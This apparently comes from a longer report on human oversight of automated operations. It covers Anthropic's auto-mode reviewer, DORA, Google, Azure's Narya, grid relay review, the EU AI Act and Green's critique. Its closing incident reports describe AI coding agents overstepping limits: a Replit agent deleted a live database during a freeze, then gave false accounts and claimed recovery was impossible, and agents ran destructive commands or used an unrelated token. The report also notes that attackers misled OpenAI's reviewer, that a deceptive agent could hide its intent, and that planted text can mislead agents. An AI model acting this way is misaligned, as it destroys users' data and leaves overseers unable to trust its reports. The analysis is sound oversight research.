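The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Software removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that a risky action is safe. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a web page or log file may contain text planted by an attacker. (A separate component scans those results before the agent reads them.)

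In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when it was also given the agent's explanations and the command results. When it was given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The restriction limits what the reviewer can check. If the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up. In the payment incident, the reviewer would see the engineer's request and the rollback command but not the memory graphs, so it could judge whether the engineer had authorised a rollback but not whether the new release caused the leak. If an alert had started the agent, the reviewer would have no user request to compare with the command. A company that wanted such a reviewer for automated operations would have to write down in advance what the agent may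 do in response to an alert.

### The reviewer's errors

The March 2026 results show what each stage contributes. The ordinary and overreaching actions came from employees' real sessions, while the data leaks were synthetic.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

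The filter would have stopped about 850 of the ordinary actions, and the slower check cleared all but about 40 of them. But the slower check also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which raised the miss rate for overreach from 6.6 to 17 percent. Adding the slower check makes sense for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands a day. For an operations agent that makes 30 requests an hour, the filter alone would raise only two or three false alarms an hour, and a company might prefer to send the flagged requests to an engineer.

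These figures partly fill a gap in the tester experiment, whose published results omitted false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer with the March error rates would block about five ordinary actions for every dangerous one. Each false alarm usually leads to a retry and doesn't need a person.

The 17 percent represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a model might also find harder to notice.

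In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer accepted this as permission to overwrite the shared history of those changes. A reviewer could make the same mistake with an operations agent, accepting "Get checkout working again" as permission to fail over the database when the engineer had only a restart in mind.

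OpenAI's reviewer blocked 90.3 percent of synthetic cases of overreach. Anthropic's was tested on different cases, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's is better. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. They also say that an agent that deliberately hid its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

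### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic tried to measure whether automated review reduces harm in real work, which a test set can't show. It used coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, all from account holders who had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity.

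Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least that severe. With the automated reviewer, the share was 2.4 percent.

The two percentages are hard to compare because both are shares of flagged sessions, and nobody outside the company knows how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harm rate would be 6.3 percent. If they flagged 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because long unattended sessions contain more that looks suspicious, the rate would be 2.4 percent. The published gap would then appear even though the two modes were equally safe. If the systems flagged fewer automated sessions than manual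 ones, the real advantage of automated review would be larger than the published gap suggests.

Users also chose their own mode, since the reviewer didn't become the default until August. Those who chose the reviewer may have had different work or better-protected systems. A difference in flagging or in users could affect every level of severity, so finding the gap at every level doesn't rule out either explanation. The company didn't publish the number of sessions, so readers can't tell how much of the gap might be due to chance.

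The comparison also leaves out sessions without prompts. These matter most for many users, because Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise switch off the prompts and have no review. A fairer test would assign the default at random and report serious harm per 1,000 sessions in each group, whether or not it was flagged.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the feature in isolated environments. By August the company was confident enough to make it the default, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with the tester experiment, unless people review a few consequential changes much more carefully than a stream of prompts. The rejection rate for plans suggests they might, but no published test shows it for production changes.

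### Outside approval of software changes

Companies approved production changes long before agents proposed them. The best-known data on this practice come from DORA, a software delivery research programme that Google now runs. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) surveyed people who work in software about how their organisations approve changes and how well they deliver software.

Respondents to DORA's survey were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever form it took, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the highest-performing group.

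The first figure is partly a result of DORA's measure of performance, which includes how often and how quickly a team releases changes. Waiting for a board reduces both. The finding about failed changes is more interesting, because the board exists to prevent failures. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often. If the payment company's board met every two weeks, the release with the memory leak might include nine other changes. Engineers would take longer to find the cause, and a rollback would remove all ten.

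A survey can't establish that outside approval caused any of this. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so companies with many failures would have more approvals even if the approvals helped. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, calls outside approval worse than having no approval process, which is a stronger claim than a correlation can support.

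The 2019 report also describes earlier research as finding that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means that more approval went with fewer failures. It is probably a mistake in the wording, since the book reports no correlation and the rest of the 2019 discussion argues the opposite.

The findings concern boards whose members are far from the work, but an approval queue can send a rollback request to an engineer who knows the payment service. DORA recommends review by a teammate, backed by automated tests. Its *Streamlining change approval* warns against putting every change through the same process, which is also the reason for sorting actions into risk tiers.

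That guidance page still relies on the survey from 2019, when people wrote nearly all the changes. Harvey (2025) reports in *DORA 2025* that AI now increases the rate of software delivery but often reduces stability. When changes are more frequent and less stable, checking them is more valuable but people find it harder to keep up, so the 2019 result could shift in either direction.

### Google's restrictions on human changes

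Google restricted what its own engineers could do by hand. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk, sets out the rule that every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an emergency procedure that leaves an audit trail.

Their reasoning starts from ordinary slips, such as a typo in a cluster name. If each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, a team of 14 has a 1.4 percent chance of at least one such outage. For 100 such teams, the chance is about 75 percent. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a large company can't rely on everyone being careful.

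In the strictest version, an engineer sends a command to a proxy, a program that holds the permissions the engineer lacks. The proxy sends a request to an approval service, which notifies colleagues. Once one of them agrees, the proxy runs the command. Other software checks prevent the shutdown of a service that is still receiving customer traffic, or limit how many machines can change at once.

Google's staff read a sample of reports on past outages and judged which ones the rule would have prevented or reduced. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimated that the rule would have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of all outages in scope. People promoting the programme made this estimate in hindsight, and it leaves out any outages that the new automation caused or that approvals prolonged. It also combines the effects of automation, software checks and human approval, so the contribution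 of the approving colleague is unknown. Czapiński and Wolafka say that the savings clearly exceeded the cost, but give no amounts.

They recommend tracking how often engineers use the emergency procedure when there is no emergency. An approval system needs one because the approval service can fail during an outage. But frequent use outside emergencies would be the same kind of warning sign as Claude Code sessions that start with the prompts off.

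Google now applies similar controls to agents. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts and fixes their causes. It needs an engineer's approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents. Separate software carries out the agent's actions and can require approval for an action the agent asked to take alone if the risk is high or production is behaving unusually. The trigger is the state of the system, which the software can measure without relying on the agent's confidence.

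AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, which makes it one of the largest known uses of an approval queue for an operations agent. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish its success rate, its approval rate or a count of harmful actions. They instead measured the effect of advice, and found in a randomised comparison that giving engineers a suggested cause reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 percent. They also expect people to rubber-stamp code in line-by-line reviews as agents write more of it, and want engineers to review designs and policies instead. This fits the figures on plans, but they give no data of their own.

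### Narya's trials on live servers

Microsoft's Narya is the only system in Zhao and colleagues' review with a controlled comparison in production, and it takes actions without a person approving each one. People decide beforehand which actions it may choose from, and Narya then tests those actions on live servers.

*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud will soon fail. Narya can then move customers' virtual machines elsewhere, stop placing new ones on the server, restart the server's operating system while preserving the machines, or do nothing. For each type of predicted failure, it randomly assigns servers to different actions and counts the interruptions customers experience afterwards. Once one action is clearly better, Narya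 uses it for all servers with that type of predicted failure. A later version gradually shifts towards the actions that are doing well but keeps trying the others, since the best choice can change.

In March 2020, Narya's choices reduced interruptions by an estimated 26 percent compared with engineers' earlier fixed rules. Perfect choices would have reduced them by 35 percent. About 79 percent of the failure predictions were correct, and they covered about half of the relevant failures.

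The trials repeatedly contradicted the engineers' expectations. Restarting the operating system had worked in a few offline tests, but it failed on all 51 servers where Narya tried it because they didn't meet the conditions for it. Moving virtual machines early off servers with one disk error made no significant difference at first, because many servers failed before the virtual machines could move. The engineers had expected it to help, since 85 percent of servers with that error failed within a week. The benefit became clear only after months and came mostly from keeping new work off the failing servers.

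An engineer at an approval queue would probably have approved those restarts, and that would have been reasonable given the information available at the time. To discover that a whole category of action doesn't work, somebody has to compare outcomes across many cases, which a reviewer can't do by looking at actions one at a time.

Narya also has limits that don't require human attention. It caps how many servers it can take out of use at once, forbids certain actions for certain faults, and returns to its starting probabilities when it has too little data. A later Microsoft system, *Deoxys* (2024), recommends actions for unhealthy servers and falls back on another policy when its model is uncertain. An uncertainty threshold can therefore trigger a safe default instead of a call to an engineer, which is useful when faults are too frequent for people to handle.

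Narya's successor has been running since 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report a further reduction in reboots of over 36 percent in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*. When the system can't move a customer's virtual machine automatically, it prompts the customer to do so before a deadline. Ozturk and colleagues don't say how many customers respond in time.

None of these trials compared actions that needed human approval with actions that didn't, but the same method could be used to do so. The payment company could randomly assign restarts either to wait for an engineer or to run and notify one, then count failed payments in both groups. Levy and colleagues start counting when Narya selects an action, not when the action begins, and the company should do the same so that the count includes harm during the wait for approval. The comparison would need many restarts.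 Even with Azure's enormous number of servers, Narya's finished trials took a median of 29.5 days, and the longest took 140. A company that fails over its database once a month would have too few failovers to test approval for them this way.

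## Legally required oversight and what its records show

An industry that pools its records can study actions too rare for one company to test. The law requires North American grid companies to review the automatic actions of their protection equipment, and they report the results in a common format. These records cover almost 20,000 actions a year. No comparable records exist yet for newer rules on AI oversight.

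### Reviewing a trip after it happens

Protective relays measure voltage and current on the grid. When a relay detects a fault, such as a short circuit on a power line, it signals a circuit breaker to open and disconnect the line, which engineers call a trip.

Nobody approves a trip beforehand. A modern relay determines within milliseconds whether to trip, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), the annual report of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. An engineer couldn't open an approval request in that time. An approval queue would therefore slow every trip, and the fault would continue to damage equipment until protection further away disconnected a larger part of the grid. For this reason, WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), published by the body that monitors the western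 grid, rates a failed or slow trip during a fault as more severe than an unnecessary trip.

The law instead requires a review afterwards, under NERC's standard PRC-004, *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*. A misoperation occurs when the whole protection system for a piece of equipment fails to work as intended. The system may fail to trip, trip so slowly that other protection operates too, or trip when it shouldn't. If one relay fails but another clears the fault properly, the event isn't a misoperation, so the records leave out many near misses.

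The current version, PRC-004-6, has these requirements:

- **R1, identify:** within 120 days of a breaker operation, the breaker's owner must determine whether its protection equipment misoperated. This applies if the owner's protection equipment opened the breaker, or if a person opened it because that equipment had failed to.
- **R2, notify:** the breaker's owner may share the protection system with another company. If it can't rule out a misoperation and hasn't traced the operation to its own equipment, it must notify the other company within the same 120 days. It must also notify a neighbour if its equipment operated as backup for the neighbour's.
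- **R3, identify after notice:** the notified company has 60 days from the notice or 120 days from the operation, whichever is later, to examine its own equipment.
- **R4:** NERC has retired this requirement.
- **R5, plan:** within 60 days of first identifying a cause, the owner of the faulty equipment must write a corrective action plan and assess whether the same problem could occur elsewhere in its system. Alternatively, it can explain in a declaration why correction is beyond its control or wouldn't make the grid more reliable.
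- **R6, correct:** the owner must carry out the plan and update it if the actions or dates change. The owner sets the timetable.

Suppose a breaker opens on March 1. Its owner has until June 29 to classify the operation. If it notifies a co-owner on that last day, the co-owner has until August 28. If the co-owner finds a cause on that date, it has until October 27 to write a plan. The companies could therefore take almost eight months to produce a plan without missing a deadline, and the repair would come after that.

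The deadline for the plan also depends on someone finding a cause. R4 used to require owners to keep investigating unexplained misoperations by taking at least one action every two calendar quarters. Since its retirement took effect in April 2021, an owner that finds no cause can declare this, end the investigation and avoid having to write a plan. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that 17 percent of misoperations in the region in 2025 had an unknown cause, and that this share had increased. Nobody has shown that retiring R4 contributed to the increase.

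PRC-004 also differs from post-action attestation in what happens after a missed deadline. The breaker doesn't change position, but the company has violated the standard. A violation of R1 gets the lowest of four severity grades if the review is up to 30 days late, and the highest if it is more than 60 days late or never done. The grades don't measure whether the review reached the right conclusion. An auditor can ask for dated evidence, which may be a test result or an analysis of the sequence of events, but may also be an email or a spreadsheet.

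### Misoperation rates since 2020

The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations. NERC publishes both counts:

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

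NERC found that the 2024 misoperation rate was lower than in the previous four years by more than chance would explain. But misoperations fell by only 3 percent from 2023 to 2024, while operations rose by 8 percent. Dividing the 2024 misoperations by the 2023 number of operations gives a rate of 6.1 percent, so more than two thirds of that year's improvement came from the rise in operations. Some of this may still be a real improvement, because more faults also give relays more chances to fail.

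Weather has a large effect on total operations, the denominator of the misoperation rate. Storms cause faults, and most of the resulting trips are correct. The number of misoperations that happen without a fault changes little from year to year. The Midwest Reliability Organization's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) points out that these have a larger effect on the rate when total operations are low. A year with few storms can therefore make protection equipment look worse even if it works as well as before.

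The national rate also hides large differences between the six regions, calculated here from the same counts:

| Region | Rate in 2020 | Rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest (MRO) | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Northeast (NPCC) | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (ReliabilityFirst) | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Southeast (SERC) | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Texas (Texas RE) | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| West (WECC) | 4.7% | 4.5% |

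Later regional figures don't continue the national improvement. In Texas, the rate rose from 4.6 percent in 2024, by Texas RE's own count, to 6.0 percent in 2025. In the MRO region, it rose slightly to 6.3 percent. The western region reported 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 percent. The difference from its 2024 rate is so small that it could easily be chance. Although the overall rate looked favourable, six of the 53 were failed or slow trips during a fault, the most dangerous kind of misoperation, which WECC considers unusually many for one quarter.

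### What the review can take credit for

These figures can't show whether PRC-004 reduces misoperations. The standard has existed since 2005, so owners were reviewing their equipment throughout the period in the table. All six regions also follow the same standard, so it can't explain why the rate fell in the Midwest and rose in the Northeast.

The misoperation rate in the MRO region fell to nearly 6 percent in 2024, its lowest in six years. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen attributes the drop to the organisation's ongoing efforts. He describes a data review and meetings with the companies responsible for about 80 percent of the region's misoperations. These took place in 2025, so they can't have caused the 2024 drop, though earlier work might have.

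ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) comes closer to crediting review itself with an improvement. Misoperations in its region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. Engineers from a regional committee examine owners' reports every quarter, which ReliabilityFirst believes improves performance. This is reasonable, because an engineer from another company may notice a wrong setting that the owner overlooked. But owners often choose not to make the committee's suggested corrections, and some forget to update a report after finding the cause. Over the same years, companies also replaced old protection designs, and ReliabilityFirst contacted owners directly about their misoperations.

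The review also affects the statistic that would measure its success. Owners classify their own operations and report them under a separate NERC data request. If 8 percent of operations are misoperations and owners recognise three quarters of them, the published rate is 6 percent. If more careful review then leads owners to recognise all of them, the rate rises to 8 percent, although the equipment hasn't changed. Something similar happened in the Northeast, where one company's new reporting criteria contributed to the increase, along with flooding and more misoperations at power plants. PRC-004 also allows owners to report a misoperation when they aren't sure, so cautious owners may look worse than careless ones.

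A fourth contributor in the Northeast was equipment that misoperated again before its owner had completed the corrective action plan. ReliabilityFirst says this can happen because companies want to restore power and often switch equipment back on after a trip without a thorough diagnosis. It recommends identifying misoperations quickly and obtaining the outages needed to investigate them. A review on day 119 meets the 120-day deadline but can't prevent a second misoperation on day 10. The deadline gives engineers time to gather evidence from several companies, but a short check before the equipment goes back into service would do more to prevent repeats.

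The review is most clearly useful for identifying causes. In the western region's 53 misoperations, incorrect settings accounted for 17, failed relays for 11 and mistakes by maintenance or construction staff for 10. At least half of the misoperations therefore came from something people had done before the relay acted. In the MRO region, human errors caused 49 percent of the 78 misoperations in the summer of 2025. A trip happens within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve, but an engineer can check a relay's settings before it enters service. An engineer can also check the rule behind an automatic database failover before it is put into use.

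That effort is justified because 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed in 2024 involved a misoperation. A better test of the standard would be to count how often the same fault recurs after an owner completes its plan, and to compare owners that had 30 days to review a trip with owners that had 120.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

PRC-004 applies to protection equipment whether or not it uses AI, and most of that equipment follows fixed rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 specifically covers AI systems, and its Article 14 sets requirements for human oversight of those the Act classes as high-risk.

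Article 14 is mainly a design requirement. The supplier must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The supplier can build them into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

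- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that work.

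These requirements fit the three designs to different degrees. An approval queue and recommend mode both let an engineer reject the system's output before it takes effect. Attestation gives the same control only where an engineer can still reverse the action. The stop button requires the supplier to define a safe state that the agent can reach even during a failover.

Article 14's requirement to be aware of automation bias is probably its weakest. People in the programming experiment knew the automatic checks were incomplete, but still missed most of the silent defects. The article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

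Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble describes these components as protecting the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and property, without being necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components.

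This leaves out much of automated operations. An AI system that disconnects an overloaded transformer to prevent a fire would probably be a safety component. The agent that rolls back the payment release probably wouldn't be, because it protects a service's availability rather than physical safety, even though a mistake could stop thousands of payments. A conventional relay with fixed rules probably also falls outside the Act's definition of AI. Companies that run servers may therefore find Article 14 useful as a design checklist even if they have no legal duty to follow it.

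The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. There are therefore no compliance records from which to judge whether Article 14 improves oversight, and there won't be any for at least another year.

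### Official advice on AI in industrial control

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in other countries published voluntary guidance for industrial operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers.

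The guidance has four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, establish governance and testing, and build safety and security practices into the system. The last principle includes human oversight and a way for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

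The agencies advise against using language models to make safety decisions in industrial environments, and hold people responsible for functional safety. This is stricter than an uncertainty threshold, because even an agent that reports 99 percent confidence would have to leave the decision to a person or to conventional safety equipment. The restriction is sensible given how often agents are confidently wrong, but the guidance does not specify how well the person must perform.

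The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, examines that person more closely in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Most of the paper's examples concern decisions about people, in areas such as benefits or policing, but the false assumptions it describes also apply to infrastructure.

According to the EDPS, a system may detect high uncertainty in an unusual situation and still carry on, because nobody has built a mechanism for it to hand over control. People may also struggle to override a system even when the rules allow it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or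 prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An on-call engineer may face similar pressure if managers measure the approval queue only by how fast it clears.

The EDPS also rejects the assumption that oversight can make up for a defective system. Errors may be too subtle for a reviewer to notice, and a company that expects reviewers to catch them may do less testing before deployment. An approval queue could thus make a company less careful about improving an agent with a poor record.

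### Names, deadlines and tests

The rules and the advice differ on whether a particular person must review the automation, by when, and whether anyone checks how well the review works:

| | Named person | Deadline | Test of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC-004 | No, the duty falls on the company | Yes, 120 days to identify a misoperation and 60 days from finding a cause to plan corrections | No, violation grades depend mainly on lateness and omission |
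| EU AI Act | In part, the user assigns trained people but need not name one for each infrastructure action | No | No required detection rate |
| CISA and partners | No, only advice on roles and responsibility | No | Advice to test the AI, but no standard for reviewers |
| EDPS | No, only advice on clear roles | No, only advice to allow enough time | Advice to audit reviewers and test them with simulated errors |

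The AI Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such requirement for AI used in critical infrastructure, and it lets suppliers of that AI assess their own compliance without an outside assessor.

PRC-004 sensibly places the duty on the company, because a relay engineer can identify a bad setting but may not have the budget to replace equipment at forty substations. Naming the reviewer is still useful because it lets an auditor ask the person who made the judgement what they looked at. The EDPS warns against making that person a scapegoat, and recommends that investigators ask why the system produced too many alerts or gave poor guidance. A rule could require the company to record who reviewed an action while keeping the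 company responsible for the result.

Regulators favor deadlines partly because they are easy to check. An auditor can tell whether a review was late by comparing two dates, but has to repeat some of the engineering work to tell whether it was correct. This may explain why PRC-004 grades lateness so precisely. The risk is that companies focus on meeting the deadline rather than on getting the review right.

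Testing reviewers is harder, but airports do it. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images of luggage. The screener doesn't know when one will appear and learns immediately whether they caught it. The software can also record each screener's detection rate.

A busy approval queue could do the same. Suppose the payment company's engineers review 1,000 requests a week, and software adds one harmless imitation of a bad request for every 200 real ones. After ten weeks, the engineers have seen 50 imitations. If they caught 40, their true detection rate for requests of that kind is probably between 67 and 89 percent. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish them from the testers who blocked 14 percent of dangerous commands. Database failovers are too rare for this method, so the company would have to use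 drills for them.

### Can an oversight duty make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. Green argues that the policies then do harm by making it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm. An agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person rather than on those who chose the algorithm.

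Green writes about governments, but a company could use an approval queue in the same way. Suppose the payment company's agent proposes a harmful rollback in one case out of ten. Without a queue, the company would have to improve the agent before using it in production. With a queue, managers may decide that the agent is safe enough because engineers check its work. If the engineers catch only 14 percent of the harmful rollbacks, 86 in every 1,000 proposals still cause harm. The queue catches some errors, but the company is less safe than if it had kept the agent out of production.

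The strength of the objection depends on what the company would have done without the queue. If it would have run the agent without any review, the queue prevents 14 harmful rollbacks in every 1,000 proposals. Green's argument is strongest where a promise of oversight persuades someone to deploy a system they would otherwise have rejected. Nobody has measured how often this happens in automated operations.

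The law can require evidence that oversight works, which is close to what Green proposes. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight is effective, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow it. The EDPS recommends external audits of how much reviewers depend on the system, and presents Laux's proposal that institutions publish the results of tests of human oversight. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure can't show whether the officers were right to agree, but it gives the public a reason to ask. Testing officers with some recommendations known to be wrong would give a clearer answer.

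PRC-004 offers some support for this reply. Because companies report their misoperations and NERC publishes the totals, grid operators can't claim that protection equipment is reliable merely because engineers review it. The published figures show that about one operation in eighteen went wrong in 2024. But they cover only the equipment's performance and don't show how many misoperations the reviewers failed to recognise, which is the evidence needed to address Green's objection.

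A duty to provide evidence could also become a formality. A company that designs its own test could plant errors that are easy to spot, or tell engineers which week the test will take place. An outside auditor should therefore choose the errors, include some from real incidents, and also count how many good requests the engineers refuse. Even a demanding test would answer only part of the objection, because an agent that proposes a bad rollback every hour is unreasonable to use even if engineers catch 90 percent of them.

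## Incident reports: where oversight worked, failed or was missing

When automation damages a live system, someone involved often publishes an account. These accounts include details that experiments and company statistics leave out, such as where an agent found a password or why an engineer let a command run. Many recent ones are about coding agents that deleted production data.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

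In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database while he was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

The only checks were written instructions. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had a directive, quoted by SFist (2025), to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still had permission to change the database, so neither instruction could prevent it from doing so.

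Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it happened. The agent had already generated false reports and user data, and when he asked it what had happened, it said recovery was impossible. But Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes, as The Stack points out. Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and recovered his data, according to Vanlightly.

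Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", as quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything, which is the same as recommend mode.

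An approval queue would very probably have prevented the deletion, provided that Replit enforced it outside the agent. Any request to change the live database during a freeze is wrong, so even a tired reviewer would have found the decision easy. Post-action attestation would have come too late to prevent the deletion but could have sped up the recovery. With a notice from the platform explaining how to reverse the deletion, Lemkin wouldn't have had to rely on the agent's false answer. Nobody recorded the agent's confidence beforehand, so it's impossible to tell whether an uncertainty threshold would have stopped it.

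### DataTalks.Club: the right command with the wrong file

alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is a first-hand account by Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club. On February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to add a new website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. The agent had advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing the setup saved $5 to $10 a month.

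Terraform keeps a state file, a record of everything it has built. Grigorev had left his on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to build everything again. He noticed a long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete the duplicates.

While the agent worked, he copied the old state file across so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then said it couldn't finish the job piece by piece and would run `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with the servers and the automatic backups.

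Two checks could have stopped the command. Terraform normally prompts for confirmation before it destroys anything, but this command included an option that skips the prompt. Grigorev also read the agent's announcement and could have interrupted, but he let the agent continue because the reasoning "looked logical". He discovered the loss when he found the course site down.

AWS, which hosted the database, found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick answer, he had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10 percent to his bill. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Because he had never fully tested his backups, software now restores a copy of the database every night and runs a query on it. Agents no longer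 run Terraform commands. They can prepare a plan, which he reviews and carries out himself.

A plain approval prompt probably wouldn't have helped, because Grigorev had in effect seen the proposal and agreed with it. Like the pilots in the consent experiment, he accepted a sensible goal and missed an error in how the automation would pursue it. A full approval packet might well have worked, because Terraform can list what it is about to destroy, and the live database would have been on the list. Grigorev had already caught one mistake that evening by looking at such a list.

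The incident also shows how damaging the gap that Hossen found in software repositories can be. The text of the command gave no sign of danger, because its effect depended on a file that the agent had just replaced. An approval tied to the original state file would have lapsed when the agent replaced it. A stop rule could also have helped, since the agent had failed to delete the duplicates by its first method and was switching to a much more drastic one.

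### PocketOS: a password in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The company's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it searched for a token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also permitted deletions. The volume turned out to hold the live database and its backups.

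The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway had a stronger check, a 48-hour window for cancelling the deletion of a volume. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that this window applied when a person deleted a volume in the dashboard, but not when a program sent the same request through Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately.

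Crane saw nothing until the volume was gone, but he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He also asked the agent for an explanation, and it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will write a plausible explanation when asked, whether or not it matches what led to the action.

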